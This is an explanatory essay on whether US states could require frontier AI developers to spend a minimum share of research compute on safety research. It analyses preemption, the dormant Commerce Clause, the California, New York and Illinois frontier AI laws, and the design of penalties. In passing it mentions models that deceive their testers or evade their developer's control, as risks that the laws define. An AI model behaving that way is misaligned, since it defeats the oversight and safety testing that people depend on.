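# Whether US States Could Require AI Developers to Do a Minimum Amount of Safety Research

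## What a safety research floor is and how state and federal power divide

A safety research floor is a legal minimum for the share of an AI developer's research compute or budget that goes to safety research. Compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Safety research is work on keeping those models from causing harm, such as finding out why a model deceives its testers or building tools to monitor and stop it. No US state has enacted a floor. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as central to all three. Whether a state could enact a floor depends mostly on constitutional law, which determines what states may regulate, what Congress may stop them from regulating,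 and what courts forbid them to do even when Congress has not acted.

A floor regulates how a company divides its resources, which the duties in those laws do not. Those duties require a developer to disclose how it handles risk, run certain tests, and report to the state when something has gone wrong. A company could meet all of them with a small safety staff and honest paperwork. A floor doesn't guarantee results either, since a developer could spend the required share and learn nothing useful.

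Because the minimum is a share, it also limits capability research (work on making models more powerful). Let *s* be the compute a developer gives to safety research and *c* the compute it gives to capability research. A 20% floor requires *s*/(*s* + *c*) ≥ 0.2, or *c* ≤ 4*s*. A developer with 6 units of safety and 94 of capability has three simple ways to comply. It can move 14 units from capability to safety, keep capability at 94 and buy enough compute to raise safety to 23.5, or leave safety at 6 and cut capability to 24, which adds no safety research.

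### Where the idea comes from

The best-known commitment of this sort was voluntary. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge was a share of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total stock later grew tenfold, the pledged chips would make up 2% of it.

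The team never got close to even that amount, according to half a dozen sources in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It drew a much smaller allocation from a budget OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly on leaving that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team actually received around 1% to 2%.

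A source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. A law setting a floor would have to specify the total to which the percentage applies, the period it covers, and the method of counting.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of who should give up compute, lists that call among the forerunners of current proposals. The one-third standard is looser than OpenAI's because a budget pays for salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" includes more than safety research.

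*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, is the fullest proposal for a compulsory minimum. It would require developers to use minimum shares of their compute for serving outside customers and for safety research. With example minimums of 70% and 25%, at most 5% would be left for capability research. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it once the rules had proved workable. It expects regulators to find safety and capability research very hard to tell apart, because most projects mix the two. Developers would therefore have to publish the code and results of any research they count towards the minimum, with some exceptions approved by auditors. A company that used the quota for capability work would then fund that work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The group has federal regulation in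 mind, though it notes in a footnote that state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals.

A percentage of all compute is easy to confuse with a percentage of research compute, but the two differ widely. Gan's model starts with a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Research therefore uses 55% of all compute, and safety is about 9% of that research compute. A floor of 20% of research compute would require 11% of all compute. A floor of 25% of all compute would be about 45% of research compute if the share for serving customers stayed the same.

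Few real figures exist for how much compute developers devote to safety research. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, though Gan notes that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. If it is roughly right, a 20% floor would more than triple Anthropic's share. Gan also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies made in September 2026, doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

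State proposals have come close to setting a floor but have not done so. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, of how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. The cap would not create a safety research floor, because a developer could shift the freed compute to customers or to ordinary model training. Capping *all* capability research at 80% of research compute would amount to a 20% floor. The monthly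 reports would, however, provide the figures that a floor needs.

The recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026 also do not set a minimum for safety research. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), they include independent testing, emergency shutdown authority and a power to cap self-improvement. By early December, no state bill that would set such a minimum had appeared in news coverage.

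### The illustrative floor

Legal questions are easier to test against a definite text. The illustrative floor borrows its coverage and penalties from California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the state's transparency law for frontier developers, and would read roughly as follows:

1. This act applies to a large frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
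2. In each calendar year a large frontier developer shall devote at least 20% of its research compute to safety research. Research compute means computing power used for capability research and safety research together, and excludes computing power used to serve customers.
3. Each year a senior officer shall certify to the attorney general the developer's total research compute, the share that went to safety research, and the method of counting.
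4. The attorney general may sue to enforce this act, and a court may impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Clause 1 would cover only a handful of companies. California legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was pending, which a California Assembly committee analysis attributes to opposition concerns. The training threshold is the weaker half of the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that some very capable models probably fall below 10^26 operations, and they propose applying the law to companies based on their yearly spending on AI research or compute. The illustrative floor partly adopts this company-level approach, because the duty covers all of a company's research once it has trained one model above the threshold.

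Most disputes would arise over clause 2. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that make training compute hard to define in law. Several also apply here, such as whether the compute that generates artificial training data counts and whether a failed run that restarts halfway counts twice. They think such questions can be answered, but in many different ways, so two states with similar statutes could end up with different totals for the same company.

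California has considered annual certification before. SB 1047, the broader safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage provided for annual certification reports from developers, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But the reliability of a certification depends on the accounts behind it, and Anthropic told investors in its share registration filing, quoted by Gan, that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

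The penalty in clause 4 looks too small to change developers' behaviour. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, by Gan's reading of the same filing. If half of that paid for research compute, raising the share for safety research from 6% to 20% would redirect about $390 million a quarter, while the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. To make developers meet the floor, a legislature would have to count each day of shortfall as a violation or tie the penalty to the size of the shortfall.

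A state must also choose what connects the developer to it, and much of the constitutional argument depends on that choice. The home-state version applies to developers that do their research, or decide how to divide their compute, inside the state. California is the obvious candidate, since so much of the industry is there. The market-state version applies to developers that offer their models to people in the state, so Vermont could adopt it as readily as California. Either version counts research compute across the whole company, including chips in data centres elsewhere. A developer could escape the home-state version by moving its research and management out of the state, and the market-state version by withdrawing its model from the state.

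### What states may do, and how federal law displaces it

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and the states keep the rest. These include a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, which lawyers call the police power. A health inspector can close a dirty restaurant kitchen, for example, without a clause in the US Constitution that specifically authorises it. Rubenstein, whose law review article *Federalism & Algorithms* favours an active role for the states, expects most AI regulation to fall comfortably within this authority. He adds that the Constitution doesn't require regulation to be efficient.

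The main limit on state power is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, which makes the Constitution and valid federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law prevails. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes several forms.

Express preemption happens when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services, so a state cannot cap airfares. A moratorium, meaning a federal law that bars states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, would be express preemption.

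Conflict preemption can override a state law even when no federal statute expressly says so. It applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out state-law claims that would have required generic drug makers to use a stronger warning label, because federal law required their labels to match the brand-name version. Conflict preemption also applies when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In 2000 the Court blocked a lawsuit that faulted a carmaker for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

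Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones consistent with federal law. Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from its airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1973 because federal law already governed aircraft noise so fully.

Many federal laws displace very little state law. The federal minimum wage statute, for example, sets a minimum of $7.25 an hour and expressly lets states set a higher one. Rubenstein is right that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law, but states can still face other legal limits when Congress has not acted.

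### The limit that applies when Congress is silent

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read that grant as also restricting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This restriction is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can lift it, as it did for insurance in 1945 when it confirmed that states could regulate and tax the industry. Where Congress has not lifted it, a challenger can attack a state law on three grounds.

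Discrimination against out-of-state businesses is the most dangerous problem for a state, because a law that favours local business almost never survives. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York schemes that let local wineries ship directly to customers but blocked or hampered wineries from elsewhere. The illustrative floor treats local and outside developers alike, but an amendment that counted only safety research done within the state towards the 20% could make it discriminatory by steering work to that state.

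Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state is regulating conduct in other states. Connecticut made beer companies promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states, which in practice restricted what they could charge in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court rejected that law in 1989, though it read the principle behind that decision narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The objection is strongest against the market-state version, because a Vermont statute would require a company in San Francisco to rearrange work on chips in Texas just because some of its customers live in Vermont.

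Under Pike balancing, an even-handed state law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The test comes from a 1970 case in which Arizona ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower already had a packing plant 31 miles away in California, and complying would have meant building a new one for about $200,000. The Supreme Court weighed that cost against Arizona's interest in the reputation of its fruit and ruled for the grower. For a safety research floor, the burden would be whatever the country loses from slower or costlier capability research, and the benefit would be the added safety of one state's residents. That benefit is much harder to measure than the cost of a packing plant.

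## What the state frontier AI laws require and how far they are from a floor

California, New York and Illinois have enacted versions of the same law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes one core template behind all three, and many passages match word for word. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Legislators in Massachusetts and Michigan have introduced frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one by July 2026, when Illinois became the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

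### The shared template

All three laws use the compute and revenue thresholds that the illustrative floor borrows from SB 53, and reserve their main duties for large frontier developers. The law firm Akerman estimates that there are perhaps a dozen of these companies. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

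The central duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten topics the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects an unreleased model from theft. None of the ten concerns how much money, staff or compute goes to safety, and the state sets no standard that the developer's answers must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, describes the duty as explaining whether and how the developer manages these risks.

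A developer must, however, comply with the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. So a company that wrote a 20% safety share into its framework would break the law by missing it. But the company could lower the number at any time, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which it made in a blog post, would have been slightly more binding in such a framework.

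Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large ones must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The laws differ more in their deadlines, checks and reach:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
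| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty, in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
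| Stated geographic reach | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Registration covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state |
| Effect of federal law | Yields where preempted; federal incident rules can substitute | Federal incident rules can substitute | Equivalent federal rules, including audits, can substitute |

An incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours in every state.

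New York's law was tougher when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of the California text and kept several New York provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the compute-spending test with a revenue test, so New York no longer has a statute that depends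 on a company's total spending on compute.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on on-site review and forbid copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the duties include following the developer's own framework, the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, and a developer that promised very little could pass.

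The bill cleared the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies may not support a floor, though. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it favored disclosure duties over "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and a required share of compute would be a prescriptive mandate.

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which would be true under the Supremacy Clause anyway. It makes a larger concession by also yielding where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, even if no federal statute overrides it. If a legislature copied that clause into a floor, a developer might argue that a large defence contract for capability research left it unable to meet a 20% minimum. Illinois's substitution clause would suit a floor better. Developers could meet the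 state minimum by meeting an equal or higher federal one, and failing to meet the federal minimum would still violate state law. Akerman points out that such a clause could let the Illinois attorney general enforce federal requirements that federal officials had chosen not to enforce.

The geographic wording would also need to change. New York's act applies to particular models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This wording covers both local research and sales to local customers, so it combines the home-state and market-state versions of the illustrative floor. But much research compute goes to experiments that never become part of a model anyone in New York uses, so a floor on a company's total research would need a clause that applies to companies.

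### What California cut on the way to SB 53

SB 53 followed the veto of a broader bill, SB 1047, and a round of amendments. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have regulated how developers built and released models as well as what they disclosed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules, and developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. SB 1047 did not require any particular amount of safety research either.

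Two of Newsom's reasons for his veto also apply to a floor. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The illustrative floor also selects companies by size, so it is open to the same objection. A supporter could answer that the largest developers have most of the compute, and that 20% of a small company's compute would support little research. Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". To meet that standard, a legislature would need a reason to think that 20% is better than 10% or 30%, and one company's estimate of its current share is not such a reason. He was open to a state acting alone, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

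After the veto, a working group convened by Newsom recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and SB 53 adopted some of that advice. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a bill with more enforcement provisions than the final law. Amendments proposed in the analysis would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The attorney general could also have issued regulations to update the definition of a large developer.

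By September, legislators had removed both provisions, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' internal-use risk assessments confidential. They replaced the attorney general's rulemaking power with a process in which the Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

Losing the audit matters more for a floor than losing the rulemaking power. The attorney general could have used that power to change which companies the law covered but not to give them new duties, so no floor could have been created by regulation. An audit would have given an outsider the right to see each large developer's records, and a floor depends on figures that only the developer holds.

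### The additions that would make SB 53 a floor

SB 53 uses compute only to determine which models it covers. It counts the operations used in a model's original training run and in later modifications. To set a floor, a legislature would first have to measure the total compute used for all of a company's research in a year, including failed experiments and models the company never releases.

The unit of measurement also matters. Suppose a developer gives safety teams 20 of every 100 chip-hours, but on old chips that perform a third as many operations per hour as the ones used for capability research. Safety teams then get 20% of the chip-hours but only about 8% of the operations, because 20 / (20 + 3 × 80) ≈ 0.08. Counting operations would remove this loophole. Counting dollars at market rental prices would narrow it, because old chips rent for less. Accountants also know how to check spending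 already.

A statute could start from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and count as safety research any work whose main purpose is to assess, reduce or control such risks. That would include work on detecting deception by a model and exclude work on copyright or biased hiring software. Mixed projects are harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may both reduce the chance of losing control of it and make it a better product. The legislature could let a company count a fixed fraction of a mixed project, or count it only if the company publishes the results, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

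A state that set a research minimum would also have to decide whether risk assessments done to comply with SB 53 count toward it. If they do, a developer could meet part of the minimum with tests it already has to run. If they don't, someone would have to separate testing a model from research into better tests, which is hard because the same experiment often does both.

The annual certificate would fit more easily into SB 53, which already penalises a large developer for failing to send the state a required document. But the law's ban on false statements would need widening, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk and compliance with the framework. The ban also exempts any statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Because honest accountants can reach different totals, that exemption would protect a wide range of totals convenient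 to the developer unless the statute set a method of counting.

SB 53 gives no agency a specific right to inspect a developer's compute records, so a floor would need to come with a power to verify compliance. Illinois's audit is the nearest model. The auditor would need logs showing which job ran on which chips, and enough detail about a sample of projects to check whether their "safety" labels were accurate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the Illinois audit because the state had not yet established standards or qualified evaluators. That objection is weaker for adding up chip-hours than for judging a safety programme, but it applies fully to checking the labels. The California Assembly has considered a bill that would define AI auditors and create a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would be a natural body to write the counting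 rules.

Employees could also help with verification. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the company's chips and notices that jobs labeled "safety" are really product work would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### A penalty large enough to matter

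SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny compared with the sums a floor would redirect. Moving five percentage points of Anthropic's research compute to safety would redirect $139 million a quarter, or about $1 million every 16 hours. This estimate uses the spending rate Gan reports for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 and again assumes that half of that spending paid for research.

Raising the safety share from 6% to 20% would redirect about $1.56 billion a year at the same rate of spending. This assumes that half the expense is research, but the conclusion would hold even if only a tenth were, because the annual figure would still be about $311 million.

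Counting each day of shortfall as a separate violation would raise the penalties, but not enough. A full year at $1 million a day comes to $365 million, less than a quarter of the $1.56 billion. New York's and Illinois's higher penalties for repeat violations would bring the total to about $1.09 billion, still short. Because these amounts are fixed, they would also deter less as compute budgets grew.

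A penalty tied to the shortfall would grow with it. Let *k* be the fine for each dollar of missing safety compute, *p* the probability that the state detects and proves the violation, and *g* the extra value the developer gets by spending that dollar on capability research instead. A developer that cared only about money would comply if *pk* > *g*. Because the developer also benefits from safety research, *g* is less than the full value of the capability research. If a dollar is worth 50 cents more in capability research and the state detects and proves half of all violations, the fine must exceed one dollar for each dollar missing. Better audits would raise *p* and allow a smaller fine.

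California's legislature has passed a penalty on this scale before, in SB 1047, which would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the compute cost of training the model for a first offence and 30% after that. If a floor applied those percentages to a year's research compute, the maximum fines for Anthropic would be about $1.1 billion and $3.3 billion, on the same assumptions. The first is less than the $1.56 billion the company would have avoided redirecting, and the second is more than twice as much. Business groups would resist fines this large. They called even SB 53's $1 million excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

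Besides fining developers, a state could enforce a floor through injunctions, which are court orders to stop breaking the law. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek them, but SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty. With an injunction, a judge could order a developer to make up the missing research the following year, and a company that ignored the order would risk contempt of court. Some developers would comply without the threat of a fine or an injunction, since a publicly traded company has reasons to avoid certifying that it broke the law.

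### Requiring disclosure alone

A state could require developers to report their safety share without setting a minimum. It would need the same measure and definition of safety research as it would for a minimum, but no required percentage or large fine. Becker's bill would require monthly reports of this kind in California. A company that used 6% of its research compute for safety would have to report that figure but could keep the share unchanged.

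New York might be able to require such reports without passing another law. The amended act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are information about incidents after they happen, plans and protocols, and frameworks. None concerns a company's resources, so a developer could argue that a rule about compute goes beyond what the legislature intended. The state could reply that the list is expressly open-ended. The office could not use this power to set a minimum, because it covers only information.

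Reports would show whether 20% is far above current practice at every large developer or only at some. Without common definitions, though, a company could raise its published share by relabelling projects as safety research. The existing laws let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and developers would probably claim that protection for their research budgets. Confidential reports to the state would avoid that dispute, but customers, investors and employees could not use them to put pressure on a company.

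As a middle option between disclosure and a floor, a legislature could add an eleventh topic to the framework by requiring each developer to state the minimum safety share it will maintain. SB 53 already requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so that number would be enforceable. But developers would choose their own minimums, and many would set them low enough to be sure of meeting them, since they would break the law only by falling short.

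## The case that states have the power and reason to act

Defenders of state AI laws have argued mostly about who may regulate, and much less about what the rules should require. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state may protect its residents' health and safety unless the Constitution or a valid federal law forbids it.
2. Congress has passed no law that stops states from regulating frontier AI developers.
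3. States routinely make rules that treat local and out-of-state companies alike, even when those rules affect business across the country.
4. States have often regulated new dangers first, and Congress has then set a national standard.
5. So a state may regulate these developers now, and has good reason not to wait for Congress.

### How well the premises hold

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, treats AI like other products. He called safety guardrails on products "a core pillar of state law for decades" in GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*, a report on President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Few people dispute this premise, because it still allows federal law to override state law.

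Some defenders doubt that Congress could stop the states at all. A commentary in Lawfare called the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. This is a weak argument against preemption in general, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and developers sell frontier models in every state. It is a stronger argument against a bare ban on state enforcement. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that preemption always rests on a federal law that regulates private actors, and such a ban might not qualify. Rubenstein notes that supporters of a moratorium could solve this problem by pairing it with a light federal framework.

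The premise about Congress is true for now. Over the past year, the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to preempt state law.

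Officials of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Rubenstein lists 40 state attorneys general, 260 legislators from all 50 states and the Republican Governors Association among its opponents. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That vote left state laws in place, but the dormant Commerce Clause still limits them because Congress has not lifted it for AI as it did for insurance.

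Wiener also argues from fairness. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), he calls it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act. This argument has political force, but Congress can lawfully do both, as it did when it deregulated airfares.

The national effects of a minimum research requirement are harder to defend than those of the laws that supporters of state regulation usually defend. In *Pork Producers*, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, though most of the farms were in other states. A federal court once struck down a New York internet law because website publishers could not tell which visitors were in New York. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay published online by the Harvard Law Review in 2026,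 concludes that one state's rule need not change the product everywhere, because platforms can now locate users and switch features on or off by state.

That reasoning doesn't cover a research floor. A developer can show a warning to users in Vermont and not to users in New Hampshire, but it has one research programme and cannot devote 20% of it to safety for Vermont alone. The essay defends existing state laws partly because they do not "mandate uniform nationwide design choices". A floor isn't a design rule, but it would be just as uniform, so its supporters need a defence that does not depend on developers complying differently in each state.

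There is good historical evidence that federal standards follow state ones. California set the country's first tailpipe emission standards in 1966, and federal standards followed for cars of the 1968 model year. But in 1967 Congress barred the other states from setting their own standards, while allowing California to apply for an exemption. A state that goes first may therefore shape the national rule and then lose the power to go beyond it. Rubenstein warns that state laws that go too far may provoke Congress to step in where more modest ones would not. A minimum research requirement seems more likely to provoke Congress than a disclosure law, and a broad federal response could override both.

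Defenders also describe the states as laboratories, where several policies can run at once and legislators can copy whatever works. The argument works well for rules on AI in hiring, for example, because employers in one state can be compared with employers in another, but it is a poor argument for requiring a minimum amount of total research. If New York required 20% and Illinois 30%, a developer covered by both would have to meet 30%, leaving no separate New York result to study. Rubenstein concedes that when the strictest state sets the standard for everyone, the laboratories start to resemble "a single lab with multiple locations". A state could still learn whether auditors can measure safety research at all, which would be useful to Congress.

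### What the defenders have endorsed

Wiener calls SB 53 a "transparency bill". He told a Washington audience in February 2026 that outsiders could now grade each company's safety protocols, and that the law would make a good national standard but should not be the last one. After winning election to Congress in November, he told MIT Technology Review that he supports whistleblower protections, testing, audits, a kill switch and a strong federal regulator, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also said of AI systems that improve themselves, "We need to slow this down". A required minimum of safety research could help do that, since it would limit capability research, but he did not list it among the measures he supports.

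Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, wanted it to require more than disclosure. The version that legislators first passed would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that failed the developer's own tests. In Connecticut Public's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025), he compared releasing such a model to tobacco companies selling cigarettes they knew caused cancer. He also argued that the act wasn't onerous because it largely held companies to promises they had already made. That argument would not support a 20% floor, because OpenAI's pledge covered only one company, which didn't keep it, and the White House accord sets no share for safety research.

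The attorneys general and EPIC have campaigned against federal override, which is different from campaigning for a research minimum. EPIC does want more than transparency. When Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on notices, EPIC objected that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Rubenstein defends the states' right to experiment without presuming that they will choose well. These arguments support a state's power to regulate AI developers, but requiring a minimum amount of safety research needs a separate justification.

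### Why competing companies underfund safety research

States have an economic reason to act. A company that pays for research that also helps its rivals and the public bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little. Trout (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and calls the product of safety research "essentially a public good".

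Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research, for three reasons. First, safety research consists mostly of ideas, and ideas and algorithms spread to other companies more easily than machines or buildings do. Second, companies must pay for exploratory research up front, however much they later sell, so if competition shrinks each company's market share, each has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. Third, work on rare catastrophes wins few customers, while a young company that falls behind a rival may lose its investors.

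Suppose five developers could each run a different $10 million safety project. Each project is worth $4 million to the company that pays for it, $3 million to each of its four rivals and $14 million to the public. Each project's total benefit is $30 million, so all five are worth doing. But a company acting alone would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so it doesn't run its project.

If all five companies have to run their projects, each still spends $10 million but gains $4 million from its own project and $12 million from the others', for a total of $16 million. A developer could therefore sensibly support a binding rule while refusing to go first. But if the rule covers only three of the five, each of those three gains $4 million + 2 × $3 million = $10 million and breaks even. This favours the market-state version of the floor over the home-state version, which would miss rivals based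 elsewhere.

Disclosure changes a developer's incentives only if somebody rewards or punishes the company for what it discloses. In the example, a developer acting alone would lose $6 million, so publishing its safety record would have to bring in at least $6 million worth of customers, staff or goodwill. That may happen for defects that customers notice, but it is less likely for a risk that has never materialised and would mostly harm people who are not customers.

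Some evidence suggests that the shortfall is real. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question included biased AI decisions among its examples of safety research, and he takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is what's neglected. He also points to reports of rushed safety tests and to the end of OpenAI's superalignment team. All this fits the theory, but a survey of opinion can't show how large the shortfall is or whether spillovers caused it. Studies of pollution control, the closest industrial comparison, have reached conflicting results on whether competition reduces spending on precautions.

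Much safety work is also profitable. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't invent facts, so companies already compete to provide them. A developer could therefore meet a floor of 20% of its compute with work it would have done anyway, and the floor would add little of the research that the market undersupplies. Limiting the definition of safety research to catastrophic risks would help, and so would the AI Futures Project's condition that only published research counts. Publication ordinarily weakens a company's incentive to do research, since rivals get the results free, but this matters less under a floor because the company must do the research either way. In the example, each rival gets the $3 million benefit only if the companies share what they learn and don't all run the same experiment.

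Trout regards public grants as essential, and suggests that the government could also require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer or one that the developers own together. Such an insurer would cover all its members' losses, so it would gain from research that helped any of them. American car insurers already fund a joint institute that rates vehicles in crash tests. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper. He doesn't propose a floor, but a floor must do better than his alternatives would. Grants have one clear advantage, because they let the state choose research that no company would pay for.

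Spillovers also cross state lines. Vermont has about 0.2% of the country's population, so its residents would receive a tiny part of the benefit from any floor it enacted. States would therefore tend to undersupply rules requiring safety research for the same reason that companies underfund the research, and the natural remedy would be a national rule. Defenders answer that no national rule exists, which justifies a state floor as a stopgap, ideally with a substitution clause like Illinois's.

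### From requiring disclosure to directing research

Even if a state can require a developer to publish its safety plans, its case for telling the developer what to research may be weaker. Disclosure leaves the company's decisions alone, and if the information turns out to be useless, the main loss is the cost of producing it. A research minimum replaces the company's decision with the legislature's. If the legislature picked the wrong percentage, the law would waste compute or leave the public with too little protection.

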